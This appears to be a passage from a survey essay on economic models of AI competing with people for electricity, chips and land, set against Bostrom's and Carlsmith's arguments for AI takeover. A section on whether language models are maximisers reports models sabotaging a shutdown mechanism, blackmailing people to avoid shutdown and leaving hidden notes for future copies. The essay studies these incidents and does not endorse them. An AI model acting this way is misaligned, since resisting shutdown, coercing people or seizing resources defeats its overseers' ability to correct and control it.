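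Theorem 3 is a partial answer to the comparison with breeding, since breeders cannot select against a trait they cannot see. But they don't need to spot every small deviation when it first appears, because they can respond once the deviations have added up, provided they still have healthy stock to breed from.

Lo and Zhao find conditions under which selection favours machines that help people. In their model, a line of AI systems occasionally suffers a failure that affects all its copies, such as a fault in shared hardware, and people can restore the copies that have been helpful. Helping uses up resources but insures the line against these failures. If failures happen in 10% of generations, helping uses up 20% of a copy's resources, and only people can restore copies, then selection favours a line in which half of the copies help, provided that people restore all the helpful copies and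 no others.

If people restore 90% of the helpful copies and 10% of the others, the favoured share falls to 39%. It is zero below about 74% accuracy, and also at 90% accuracy if the AI systems can restore themselves with about a third of people's capacity. So in this model too, people need to know which machines are helping them, but imperfect knowledge can be enough. A line that helps slightly less loses restored copies in proportion, whereas in Ely and Szentes's model a slightly worse machine runs almost no extra risk of detection.

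Even then, selection may favour less help than people need to survive. Lo and Zhao add that checking which systems deserve restoring takes effort but benefits everyone, so people may leave it to others.

### Trading without the AI

In Ely and Szentes's model, consumers get everything from machines. Two other models let people withdraw and trade with each other instead. In *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026), each agent, human or AI, always divides its money in the same proportions between its own products and everyone else's. The total amount of money is also fixed, so money moves as a Markov chain, in which each period's distribution depends only on the one before. Agents care only about their average benefit per period in the very long run.

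This makes buying from others less attractive than it looks. When two agents spend everything on each other, each holds half of the money on average. If one agent buys only its own products while the other still buys from it, the first ends up with all the money. So buying from the other agent is worthwhile only if the other's products give at least twice as much benefit per dollar as its own.

In the case closest to advanced AI, there are two AIs and two people, and either AI offers any buyer more per dollar than either person does. The AIs therefore never buy from people. A person who keeps buying from an AI eventually runs out of money and gets nothing. In equilibrium, people trade only with people and AIs only with AIs, so people gain nothing from the AIs, however capable the AIs are.

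Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, reach a similar result with a Markov decision process, in which agents discount the future and choose what to buy whenever they have money. Three of them also worked on the earlier paper, so the result is not independent support. In their example, one unit of wealth passes between the agents, and the single AI buys only from itself. The first person gains 100 by buying from the AI or 5 by buying from the second person. The second person gains 80 by buying from the AI or 100 by buying from the first person.

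If the first person buys from the AI, the wealth never comes back. If the two people buy from each other, it returns every second period, and the first person's purchases are worth 5/(1 − γ²) in total, where γ is the discount factor. This exceeds the 100 gained by buying from the AI only if γ is above about 0.975. With γ at 0.95, it is about 51, so the first person buys from the AI and gains 49. The second person loses future purchases worth about 974. Both would be better off if the second person could pay the first not to buy from the AI.

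Such a loss to other people is a more convincing warning than the claim that superintelligence may be useless. Cai and colleagues value only the long-run average, so a cure for cancer that someone buys once has no value in their model. Both models also rule out trade based on comparative advantage. They fix what a unit of money buys, so people who are running out of money can't cut their prices to attract business from an AI.

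In these models, people who withdraw are no worse off than before AI arrived, but only because the models, like Restrepo's argument about a zone without AI, leave out competition for land and energy.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power through choices that each look sensible, without any AI seeking power or disobeying anyone. It extends the reasoning of the intelligence curse, in which rulers neglect people they no longer need, to economies and cultures as well as states. Losses in one area also make the others harder to defend. For example, people with less economic power have less influence over politics, and politicians then have less reason to protect their incomes.

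The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that "gradual" may mean only a few years. He describes the danger as the second phase of a longer problem. After people have learned to make AI do what they intend and prevented catastrophic misuse, they still need a stable way to keep control as AI becomes more capable and competitive than they are at nearly everything.

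Transparency would solve Ely and Szentes's problem but not necessarily this one. A company could replace its staff with AI systems that it understood perfectly and that followed every instruction. If its competitors did the same, workers could lose their bargaining power even if no machine copied itself too often.

People can lose their work without becoming poor if they own the scarce inputs, as in Korinek's model. Nobody works in the transparent version of Ely and Szentes's economy either, yet people consume as much as the technology allows. Gradual disempowerment would leave people poor only if they started with little property or lost what they had.

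Kulveit and colleagues have an answer, since the model assumes that states will keep protecting property. Whether governments would continue to honour the claims of people they no longer need is mainly a political question. Their argument is informal and gives no threshold at which human influence starts to collapse, which makes it hard to test. They also say little about how people would react. If AI systems reliably do what their users want, users can ask them to watch for a loss of influence and help organise against it. That would work best early on, while governments and companies still depend on the people objecting.

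## Measured competition for electricity and chips

In Korinek's model, competition for land crowds people out because the supply of land is fixed. Whether competition for electricity and chips does the same depends on how much their supply grows when AI companies want more. Data centres have been buying both on a large scale for several years, so economists can start to measure this response. The buyers are firms serving human customers, so the data don't show what an AI with its own goals would want.

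### How far a price has to rise

An elasticity is the percentage by which a quantity changes when its price changes by 1%. Suppose data centres want extra electricity equal to 5% of everything now sold, and will pay whatever it costs. The price rises until the extra output from producers and the cutbacks by other users add up to that 5%, which gives

price rise (%) = increase in demand (%) / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity).

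The share of the new use that comes out of other people's consumption equals the demand elasticity divided by the same sum. The table applies this to three markets.

| Supply | Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Price rise | New use taken from other users | Change in other users' spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 0.2 | 0.1 | 16.7% | one third | +14.7% |
| Responsive | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5% | one quarter | +1.2% |
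| Fixed | 0 | 0.5 | 10% | all of it | +4.5% |

Prices rise by far the most in the tight market, yet other users give up only a little more electricity than in the responsive market. They mostly keep using electricity and cut back on something else to pay for it. A small drop in household electricity consumption is therefore poor evidence that households are unharmed. The 0.1 figure is realistic for electricity, since *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) cites it as a central estimate for US customers in the short run.

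Supply elasticities usually rise with time. Over a month, a grid can use only its existing power stations, but over ten years companies can build new ones if they can get turbines, transformers and permits.

### A small share of the world's electricity

*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency, estimates that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or 1.5% of the world's total. Its central projection for 2030 is about 950 terawatt-hours, which would be about 3% of the total and slightly more than Japan uses today.

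The projection has hardly changed since the IEA's 2025 report, although spending has risen. Capital expenditure by five large technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025 and should grow by another 75% in 2026, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The agency thinks shortages of energy equipment and chips are holding back construction.

Demand from data centres grew by 17% in 2025, and demand from AI-focused ones by 50%, compared with 3% for electricity as a whole, as Enlit reports from the same IEA study. The growth in data centre demand works out to only roughly 70 terawatt-hours of a worldwide increase of more than 900. Industry, household appliances and commercial buildings were still the main sources of growth, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026).

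The IEA expects data centres' electricity use to grow by 2030 by about 1.4% of the world's present consumption. Even with the tight elasticities, that would raise prices by less than 5%. But electricity isn't traded in a single world market, and data centres cluster, so prices could rise more in some places. Watten and colleagues report that data centres used about 4.5% of US electricity in 2024 and more than 20% of Virginia's, and the US share could reach 9% to 17% by 2030.

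### Wholesale prices

Grid operators run the cheapest power stations first, and in a competitive wholesale market the last one they need sets the price for all of them. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, puts the average running cost per megawatt-hour at $31 for a US coal unit, $47 for a gas unit and $356 for an oil unit. Another data centre barely changes the price while some gas plants are idle, but the price can rise more than sevenfold in an hour when all of them are running and an oil unit has to start.

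Kay and colleagues simulated the US grid hour by hour from 2021 to 2025, with and without data centres. They found that data centres had raised wholesale prices by 2% to 6% on average, depending on how intensively the centres ran. Data centres used about 4.5% of the country's electricity, so a crude calculation suggests a supply elasticity between 0.75 and 2.25, much nearer to the responsive market than the tight one. The simulation uses the same power stations in both cases, so it probably overstates the effect wherever companies built or kept open a plant because of data centres.

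The increase varied widely by region. It was more than 10% in the region covering Virginia and the Carolinas, but less than $1 per megawatt-hour in Texas, which has the second-largest concentration of data centres. Kay and colleagues think the likely reason for the small increase in Texas is that the state has built more new supply than anywhere else in the country.

In one of the middle scenarios, data centres added $34 billion to the value of fossil-fuelled generation at market prices over the period, but only $22 billion to its running costs. The remaining $12.6 billion was rent from buyers to plants that would have run anyway. More than half of that rent arose in areas where regulated utilities own the plants, and regulators there should eventually return it to customers.

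The same model gives much larger numbers for 2028, with wholesale prices up by 20% under a moderate build-out and 50% if every announced data centre opens and runs flat out. Kay and colleagues call that last scenario highly improbable. I̶t̶

 also rests on a fixed list of planned power stations, so higher prices don't prompt anyone to build more.

*Power Hungry* (Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach, using an International Monetary Fund model that links many countries and industries and lets supply respond. The IMF (2025) concludes, as the formula implies, that prices rise only a little if supply responds enough. It adds that uncertainty about future demand may delay investment and raise prices.

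### What other producers lose

*The Energy Cost of AI and Data Centers* (Darmouni, Lehner and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to measuring competition between AI and the rest of production. It examines how 420 planned US data center developments, totaling about 113 gigawatts by 2035, would affect output in the rest of the economy.

If nobody builds new generating capacity, output outside the data-centre sector falls by about $20 billion a year, or 0.07% of GDP, according to HEC Paris' *AI Data Centers Amplify Grid and Energy Price Risks* (2026). The loss is small because many fossil-fuel plants have spare capacity and electricity makes up only about 2% of production costs. Generators' profits rise by about $60 billion a year, three times what other producers lose.

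Two thirds of the loss falls on Texas, Virginia and the Carolinas, where wholesale prices rise by 20% to 40%. Kay and colleagues found a tiny effect in Texas, but they studied a period when prices stayed low while companies kept building new supply. Darmouni and colleagues ask what happens if companies stop. With enough new local supply, the loss almost disappears. That supply would require $300 billion to $800 billion of investment, and it has become more expensive to build. Estimates of the capital cost of an efficient gas plant are 65% higher than projections made before 2022.

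The annual model can't capture blackouts or the hours when the grid is under most strain. Spare capacity keeps the average price down, but grids also rely on it in heatwaves, and data centres use some of it up.

### How a large customer can lower the bill

Wholesale electricity prices can rise without raising customers' bills. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of 600 for its lines and substations, and sells 100 units of electricity that it buys at 4 each. Its average rate is 10 per unit. A data centre then adds 10 units of demand and pushes the wholesale price up to 4.5 for everyone. The utility's costs are now 600 + 110 × 4.5 = 1,095, or 9.95 per unit. The wholesale price has risen 12.5%, but the average rate has fallen slightly because the data centre helps pay for the lines. If connecting it requires another 80 in fixed costs, the average rate rises to 10.68 instead.

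Watten and colleagues looked for the effect of data centres on electricity prices in US data from 2015 to 2024. Developers may choose places where they expect electricity to stay cheap, so a direct comparison of states could mislead. The researchers therefore used the 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow those highways, and data centres tend to follow the cables. Controlling for population and GDP, the plan presumably has no other effect on today's electricity prices.

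They found that each 10% increase in data-centre capacity lowered residential rates by about 0.4%. I'd treat

 the size of that effect with caution. The highway plan is a fairly weak predictor of where data centres went, and the plausible range runs from about 0.1% to 1.2%. For 2019 to 2024 alone, the estimate is only half as large. Watten and colleagues calculate that data centres cut the average household's rate by 6% over those years, but the estimate for the same years implies about 3%. Two of the three also work at EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute.

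The direction of the effect is easier to believe. States where demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 generally had smaller price increases, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026), a Columbia University review with funding from Google.org. But the review also reports that residential prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, for reasons that vary by region, and that new equipment now often costs more than the old equipment its cost is averaged with. Watten and colleagues warn that supply constraints could reverse their result.

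*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models 371 data-centre projects announced in Texas, totalling 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In its representative case, household electricity costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase. The increase is 0.92 cents if companies can build gas plants near the data centres, and 1.87 cents if data centres don't share the cost of transmission lines.

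### A large price rise and very little new supply

The clearest case of tight supply is PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. Besides buying electricity, PJM holds capacity auctions, which pay the owners of power stations to be available in a future year. The price went from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $325 for 2028/29, and the yearly total from $2.2 billion to $16.4 billion, according to The Energy News Beat, in *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?*

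Despite an elevenfold price rise, the July 2026 auction secured only 525 megawatts of new plants and upgrades (PJM 2026). That was 0.4% of the capacity it bought and a small fraction of its 6,831-megawatt shortfall.

Much of this is because the auction took place less than two years before the capacity had to be available, while buyers of gas turbines can wait as long as seven years for delivery. A cap also held the price at $325. Phillips points out in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere* that PJM's simulation without the cap gives a price of $554.72 and a total of $29.7 billion. But owners had offered only about 1,300 megawatts more than PJM bought, so nearly all of the extra $13.3 billion would have gone to plants that were already selling. A higher price might have encouraged construction for later years. With the cap, some of the scarcity leads to smaller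 reserves instead of higher bills.

Electricity capacity is also becoming more expensive for other producers. A factory that draws 10 megawatts paid about $6,000 a month for capacity in 2024 and will probably pay around $70,000 in 2028, according to an estimate in Utility Dive.

PJM's independent market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of capacity charges over four auctions, or 46% of the total, to forecast data-centre demand (Phillips, *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs*). Customers with long-term contracts don't pay the auction price, so the amount that reached bills is smaller. Because the charges reflect forecast demand, people are paying now for data centres that may never open. PJM planned a special purchase of about 6,800 megawatts to cover the shortfall, but after utilities lowered their forecasts, analysts thought it might need as little as 630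 megawatts (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

The federal energy regulator accepted the plan for that purchase in September 2026 but suspended it until 28 February 2027, largely over who should pay (National Law Review, *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*). PJM filed a revised version in October. Its next regular auction is scheduled for 9 to 15 December, but consumer advocates from five states have asked the regulator to postpone it. The monitor expects data-centre forecasts to add another $5 billion to $10 billion.

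### Grid connections and the queue

A data centre operator that can afford any price for electricity still needs a grid connection, and in most places it can't pay to skip the queue for one. Utilities and regulators decide who connects, when and on what terms.

Rivera Rivota and colleagues report that Delaware has paused all new connections above 25 megawatts while it works out a special rate for large customers. Ohio temporarily stopped signing up new data centres and has since introduced minimum payments for very large users. PJM offers faster connections to data centres that bring their own generation. In July 2026 its board also proposed cutting off some data centres during shortages (Howland, 2026, *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*).

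The elasticity formula doesn't apply to a pause on new connections, because the pause stops the extra demand before it can raise the price. Existing customers keep their electricity at the old price. The burden falls on whoever is waiting to connect, and a limit based on size treats a new factory like a data centre. A pause also makes existing connections, like the one at Hawesville, more valuable.

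Minimum payments require a data centre to pay for its share of the power lines whether or not it uses them, so other customers are less likely to have to cover the cost if AI demand is lower than expected. They also discourage developers from reserving capacity in several places at once, which should make demand forecasts more reliable.

Some companies avoid the queue for a grid connection by building their own power stations on site. In the model by Darmouni and colleagues, this leaves output in other industries almost unchanged, since the new demand and the new supply both stay off the public grid. The companies then compete with utilities for gas turbines instead.

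### Memory chips

The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins several chips into one unit, among the bottlenecks for data centres, alongside turbines, transformers and grid connections. Memory is a rival resource, much like electricity. AI processors need fast, high-bandwidth memory, which takes roughly three times as much silicon wafer per gigabyte as the ordinary memory in phones and laptops. A factory that switches wafers to AI memory therefore gives up about three gigabytes of ordinary memory for each gigabyte it gains.

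In December 2025 Micron, one of the three companies that make most of the world's memory chips, announced that it would stop selling to consumers under its Crucial brand to supply larger customers. In this case, larger customers crowded out consumers because the seller chose to supply them instead. Consumers could still buy other brands, but they had fewer suppliers to choose from.

Other buyers can probably cut back on memory more easily than on electricity. A phone maker can put less memory in each phone, and a laptop owner can wait another year to upgrade, but a household can't easily halve its electricity use. Suppose, for illustration, that the supply of memory has an elasticity of 0.1 within a year and other buyers' demand has an elasticity of 0.4. If AI companies want extra memory equal to 20% of the market, the price rises by 40% and other buyers give up four fifths of the amount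 the AI companies gain. If the demand elasticity were only 0.1, the price would double and other buyers would give up half of the amount the AI companies gain.

Manufacturers can expand the supply of memory, so it is not a fixed factor, but new factories take years to build. Manufacturers have repeatedly responded to high prices by building so much capacity that prices later collapsed. If they do so again, buyers of phones and laptops will pay more for a few years and may then get cheaper memory than they would have without the AI boom. The shortage will go on longer if manufacturers hold back because they doubt that AI demand will last.

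## How the economic models compare with philosophical accounts of runaway optimisation

The companies that buy chips and electricity today stop buying when the price exceeds what their customers will pay. In runaway optimisation, by contrast, a very capable system pursues one goal until it has absorbed the resources that everything else needs. The best-known argument for expecting this comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and it comes down to five claims:

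1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
2. Almost any final goal gives an AI system a reason to acquire resources.
3. Once AI systems can improve AI, their capability may grow very fast.
4. Fast growth may put one system so far ahead that nobody can stop it.
5. That system will take the resources people need, unless its goal gives it a reason not to.

Most of the dispute is about the first four, because the last follows fairly directly from them.

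### Objections to the argument

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any goal. Developers train language models on human writing and then reward answers that people like, so a system's goals could end up close to human ones even if far stranger goals are possible. But training has surprising side effects. *An Economy of AI Agents* mentions an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write code with security holes. The model then also suggested that a user with marital troubles try hiring an assassin, which nobody had trained it to do. The orthogonality thesis is probably true, but it doesn't establish how often training will produce a dangerous goal.

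Another objection, which *The Selfish Machine* attributes to Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, is that the desire to dominate is a product of evolution, and AI systems did not evolve. Defenders of the argument reply that instrumental convergence doesn't require such a desire. The reply seems right, but it doesn't establish how many resources an AI would take.

The idea of very fast growth goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he imagined a machine that could far surpass every human intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Bostrom expresses the speed of improvement as a fraction:

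rate of improvement = effort / difficulty of improving further.

Nick Bostrom calls the effort put into improving a system optimisation power, and the difficulty of improving it recalcitrance. Drawing on the history of hardware and software, he considers a case in which capability has been doubling every 18 months. If human effort was steady, difficulty must have fallen in inverse proportion to capability. If the system then takes over the work of improving itself, effort also rises in proportion to its capability. The first doubling then takes 13 months, the second six and a half, and the third just over three. In this model, capability becomes infinite after 26 months.

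Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that forecasts of this kind rest on poorly supported growth assumptions. According to a *Summary* of his paper, hardware improvements over the past 50 years have brought diminishing gains in intelligence, which suggests that further gains have become more difficult. If this difficulty rises in proportion to capability, it cancels out the system's growing effort. A system that starts at the same speed as before will then take 26 months to double its capability and another 52 months to double it again.

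Neither calculation is very secure, because intelligence has no agreed unit and the results depend on how one measures it. Thorstad's evidence also comes from decades when people made almost all the improvements. Still, Bostrom's argument requires the difficulty of further improvement to fall or stay low, and a short period of rapid progress would not show that it will.

A contributor to *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, an online discussion, compared two kinds of self-improvement. In the computer game Factorio, mining machines produce the materials for more mining machines, and their number grows exponentially until they cover every patch of ore. A compiler, a program that turns code into a form computers can run, can compile an improved version of itself. Repeating this with increasingly thorough settings may keep helping a little, but it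 won't lead to explosive improvement.

Critics of Thorstad reply that growth can accelerate even if research gets harder, as long as machines also build more machines. Suppose that the number of machines initially increases by 10% a year, and that each doubling of their number makes them only 7% more productive. After 50 years there will be about 1,000 times as many machines, and growth will still be speeding up. Without the productivity gains, there would be about 150 times as many.

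A fixed factor can reverse this result. If land earns 20% of income in the same example, each extra machine adds less to output, so after 50 years there are only about 58 times as many machines and growth is slowing. The speed of an intelligence explosion may therefore depend on the same scarce inputs that people and machines compete for. An explosion that came purely from better software would largely escape this limit.

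Bostrom says that an AI has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead is large enough for it to dominate the world. Suppose the leading system is six months ahead of its nearest rival and both improve at the same rate. The leader is 1.26 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every 18 months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. The argument for a single dominant AI is therefore much weaker if growth is gradual. Rivals might also narrow the gap by copying the leader, and factories and power stations take time to build however clever their designer is.

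*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, puts less weight on very rapid growth, self-improvement and a single dominant actor. Carlsmith considers AI systems that can plan and that understand their own situation, and estimates the probability of six steps, each assuming the previous ones: people will be able to build such systems by 2070 (65%); they will have strong incentives to do so (80%); safe systems will be much harder to build than merely attractive ones (40%); some systems will seek power in harmful ways (65%); this will grow until people permanently lose control (40%); and that loss will be a catastrophe (95%). The product is about 5%, although he later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

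*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes the power-seeking in Carlsmith's argument as something that could disempower humanity "in aggregate". Many AI systems could together take what a single system takes in Bostrom's account. The objection that an AI will have rivals is therefore good against Bostrom's argument but much weaker against Carlsmith's.

### The argument and four economic models

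The table compares Bostrom's argument with the four economic models that deal most directly with people losing resources to AI.

| | Agents | Does the AI have goals? | Where its power comes from | Does it need people? | What causes or prevents human loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | One AI far ahead of everyone else | Yes, almost any | Rapid self-improvement | Only at first | People lose unless the AI's goal protects them |
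| Gans | One AI, many people, and any specialist AIs it switches on | Yes, such as paperclips | Resources it spends on strength, or a specialist | No, it wants only what they hold | The cost of strength, or fear of its own specialist, can stop it |
| Thompson | People and one or more AIs | Yes, one that requires zinc | Assumed from the start | Yes, as producers | Sanctions, escape to a rival AI, or patience can protect people |
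| Korinek | Populations of people and machines | Not necessarily | Productivity and ownership | Not if machines can do all the work | People lose if they don't keep enough land or other scarce inputs |
| Ely and Szentes | Many firms, machines and consumers | No | Copying itself | Firms supply its electricity | People lose if buyers can't detect excess copying |

Bostrom asks what a system would do if nobody could stop it. Economists look for an equilibrium, in which every agent does the best it can given what the others do, so they have to specify rivals, prices and costs. Gans still gets Bostrom's result when his AI is stronger than everyone else and never has enough. In the contest model, people net 25 out of 100 on average against an equally effective AI, but only 0.01 against one that is 99 times as effective. Bostrom's argument is roughly the case where the AI's advantage is enormous,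 so much of the disagreement is about how large the advantage will get and whether only one AI will have it.

The economists also rely on different safeguards. Gans's AI holds back because it can't control a stronger specialist. Thompson studies what he calls a harder case, in which the AI can control any AI that works for it, but his AI still benefits from human output. An AI that could control its specialists and had no use for human workers would escape both safeguards.

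Property rights are the other main point of disagreement. In Korinek's model, people can prosper if they own the land, and most economic work on wages also assumes that owners will receive their rent. A philosopher who expects a superintelligence to take what it wants would say that this assumes what is in dispute, which is whether people could keep their property. Economists can't answer by pointing to the law, because it may not be possible to enforce the law against a superintelligence.

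Thompson points to research on cooperation without a state, including studies of pirate crews, medieval merchants and the Mafia, who all kept order without relying on a government. This is useful evidence that property doesn't always need a police force to protect it. But a merchant who cheated still needed other merchants to trade with, and no pirate was thousands of times more capable than the rest of the crew, as an advanced AI might be compared with humans.

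Gans suggests that restrictions on what AIs can own might even be self-enforcing, because an AI could gain more from the protection of property rights than from breaking them. This depends on his result that an AI will stay weak because it fears its own specialists, since a strong AI would need much less protection.

Two of the economic models don't require a runaway agent, an intelligence explosion or a decisive advantage. Korinek's machines could outbid landless people for land and energy while obeying every law. Ely and Szentes mention the paperclip story in their introduction, but the machines in their model have no goals and assist people in production without directly competing with them. People lose in that model because the market keeps buying machines that devote slightly too much of their output to copying themselves.

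The remedies therefore differ. Giving an AI the right goal would remove Bostrom's problem. In Ely and Szentes's model, well-designed software is enough only if the machines it makes are also well designed, as are the machines they make in turn, and so on. In Korinek's model, a perfectly obedient machine could still impoverish a landless worker if somebody else owned it.

### Whether language models are maximisers

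An economist calls an agent a maximiser if its choices are consistent enough to fit a utility function. A person who stops eating when full can be a maximiser in this sense. A paperclip maximiser is also insatiable, which is a much stronger condition. Evidence that a language model has consistent preferences would not show that its demand for resources is unlimited.

Researchers can test a model's consistency by offering it many pairs of outcomes and looking for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. Hadfield and Koh cite five papers from 2023 to 2025, including one by Mazeika and colleagues, in which language models' behaviour was consistent with maximising expected utility (the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability). They add that the models had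 learned from economics textbooks, among much else, so some of this behaviour may be imitation.

Two studies point the other way. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) challenged the idea that language models have stable preferences that people can reliably steer. Raman and colleagues (2025) found that almost all the models they tested did barely better than guessing on problems about maximising profit. This second result matters less, because newer models are much better at mathematics, and an agent can have a goal without being good at calculating how to achieve it.

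Some language models have behaved as the theory of instrumental goals predicts. Hadfield and Koh report that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, and that Claude, in Anthropic's safety tests, tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. Claude also tried to leave hidden notes for future copies of itself when it expected to lose its memory. These incidents show that language models can act to preserve themselves, but not that they do so consistently or in pursuit of one lasting goal.

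Evidence from 2026 is also mixed. During the July attack on Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents gave up their own computing environments to pass information to other agents. This would make sense for an agent that cared about the group's results, but it doesn't look like a drive for individual survival. Zhang and Shang's agents kept competing for useless energy, which looks more like habit than maximisation.

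It isn't clear what has the preferences. Pilgrim and colleagues ran all their agents on the same language model, but different instructions made the agents careless in one market and accurate in another. A language model may therefore behave like a maximiser under some instructions and not others, without having any lasting goal of its own.

A system might also change its preferences deliberately. Hadfield and Koh suggest that an AI could adopt a new goal because it would serve the current one. For example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips might make itself vengeful to deter people from interfering, and so make more paperclips. Its preferences would look unstable to an observer, even though it had changed them to serve its original goal.

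On present evidence, the paperclip maximiser is a poor description of language models, but a system could be dangerous without fitting that description. Partly for this reason, Carlsmith's argument doesn't rely on utility maximisation. It requires only that some capable systems plan well and seek power in ways that people can't correct. The growing use of AI systems for long tasks makes this weaker assumption more plausible than it was when people used language models mainly to answer questions.

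### Weighing growth against extinction

Another group of economists assigns a probability to an AI catastrophe and asks how much risk people should accept in return for growth. According to Thompson's summary of a 2024 paper, the Stanford economist Charles Jones found that explosive growth is worth the risk of extinction only if people's utility is close to logarithmic, so that each doubling of consumption is worth about as much as the last, or if people expect AI to lengthen their lives considerably.

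To see why, suppose that consumption today is 1, a year of life with consumption c is worth 6 + ln c, and extinction is worth 0. AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% annual risk of extinction. People can stop using it whenever they like and keep what they have gained. Each extra year of use adds 0.1 to utility but carries a 1% chance of losing all of it, so they stop when utility reaches 10, after 40 years. By then there is a 33% chance that everybody has died. If people have survived, their consumption is 55 times as high as today.

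If a year is instead worth 7 − 1/c, utility starts at 6 again but can never rise above 7, however much people consume. People stop after about four and a half years, having accepted a total risk of about 4%. They would refuse any single gamble with a risk above one in seven, even for unlimited wealth.

Other papers reach different conclusions from similar trade-offs. Jones (2025) estimates that it would be worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to avert catastrophic risk from AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological progress can reduce the total risk, because it also brings safety technology sooner.

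In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner compare scenarios ranging from extinction to abundance. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI will destroy humanity.) They find that people should be willing to spend heavily on safety and in some cases should prefer not to develop advanced AI at all. In *The economics of AI apocalypse*, Pethokoukis took the paper as a sign that some people who talk about caution really want to end AI development. That reading seems too strong, because the paper's result against developing AI holds only in some cases.

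These calculations leave out competition for resources. The 1% risk in the example is an assumption, and it stays the same regardless of who owns the power stations or whether an AI would gain by seizing them. Thompson objects that this work assumes a misaligned AI will do harm and ignores the AI's incentives.

The omission can change the answer. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that an AI becomes able to seize everything people need, and a 20% chance that it would gain by doing so. The annual risk is then 1%, and people with logarithmic utility use AI for 40 years. If AIs learn to run mines and power stations without human workers, the chance that they would gain from seizure might rise to 60%, raising the annual risk to 3%. People should then not use AI even for the first year, because they would risk 0.18 of utility to gain 0.1.

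The calculations also tend to represent people by an average. In Korinek's economy, average consumption could rise enormously while landless workers could no longer afford food. This would count as a success in a model whose only possible outcomes are extinction and growing prosperity.

Growiec expects AI to pursue what he calls "local control maximization", a set of aims that covers Bostrom's instrumental goals, including acquiring resources. It might also have a final goal, such as making paperclips, but it doesn't need one, just as humanity probably has no purpose beyond surviving and multiplying. These AIs would behave much like Korinek's machines. But estimating how much land or energy they would leave for people would require adding those inputs to the growth-versus-risk calculation.

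### The demand for a formal model

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, has repeatedly asked people who predict an AI catastrophe to write down a model of it. In a 2023 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself*, he asked for a refereed paper in a leading science journal, with a formal model or calibration showing that the risk is fairly high. GPT-4 couldn't name one, and neither could the people he asked. He argued that if the risk were even 30%, someone should be able to model the basic mechanics, though he accepted that the lack of a model didn't prove the claims wrong.

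Gans and Korinek had already produced relevant models, but neither model had yet appeared in a journal, and Gans's main result was reassuring. Neither estimated the probability of a catastrophe, so Cowen was right that nobody had produced quite what he wanted.

*Tyler Cowen's challenge* quotes a podcast interview in which Cowen compared AI with COVID and climate change, for which researchers have built many models, some using data. One reply was to imagine someone ten million years ago asking for a testable model of whether the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten those of ground sloths. The two lived on different continents, and a sloth could have crushed a chimpanzee. No trend in the data would have shown the danger, and anyone who predicted it would have had to speculate about the invention of weapons. The example shows that a real danger can leave no data in advance, but one could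 defend an imaginary danger in the same way.

Another contributor to *Tyler Cowen's challenge* thought mathematics would only give a false impression of knowledge at this stage. Someone else suggested Carlsmith's argument as a model but doubted that Cowen would like it, partly because it requires every step to happen. Six steps with a probability of 80% each give a combined probability of only 26%, and the calculation leaves out any route to disaster that skips a step, such as landless people losing out in an ordinary market. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* offers a live model that readers can explore. Such models help people find where they disagree, but they don't explain why an AI would take resources or what would stop it.

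Someone also sent Cowen a simple simulation in which AI systems become better aligned at first, then much worse once their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. According to its author, Cowen agreed it was cool but not actual evidence.

*Where's the foom?* supports Cowen's request by pointing to earlier risk assessments. Before the first atomic bomb test, scientists at Los Alamos considered whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and physicists later studied whether particle colliders could create dangerous black holes. These are good precedents for demanding a calculation, but the physicists could use well-tested laws, and nobody has comparable laws for how a superintelligence would behave.

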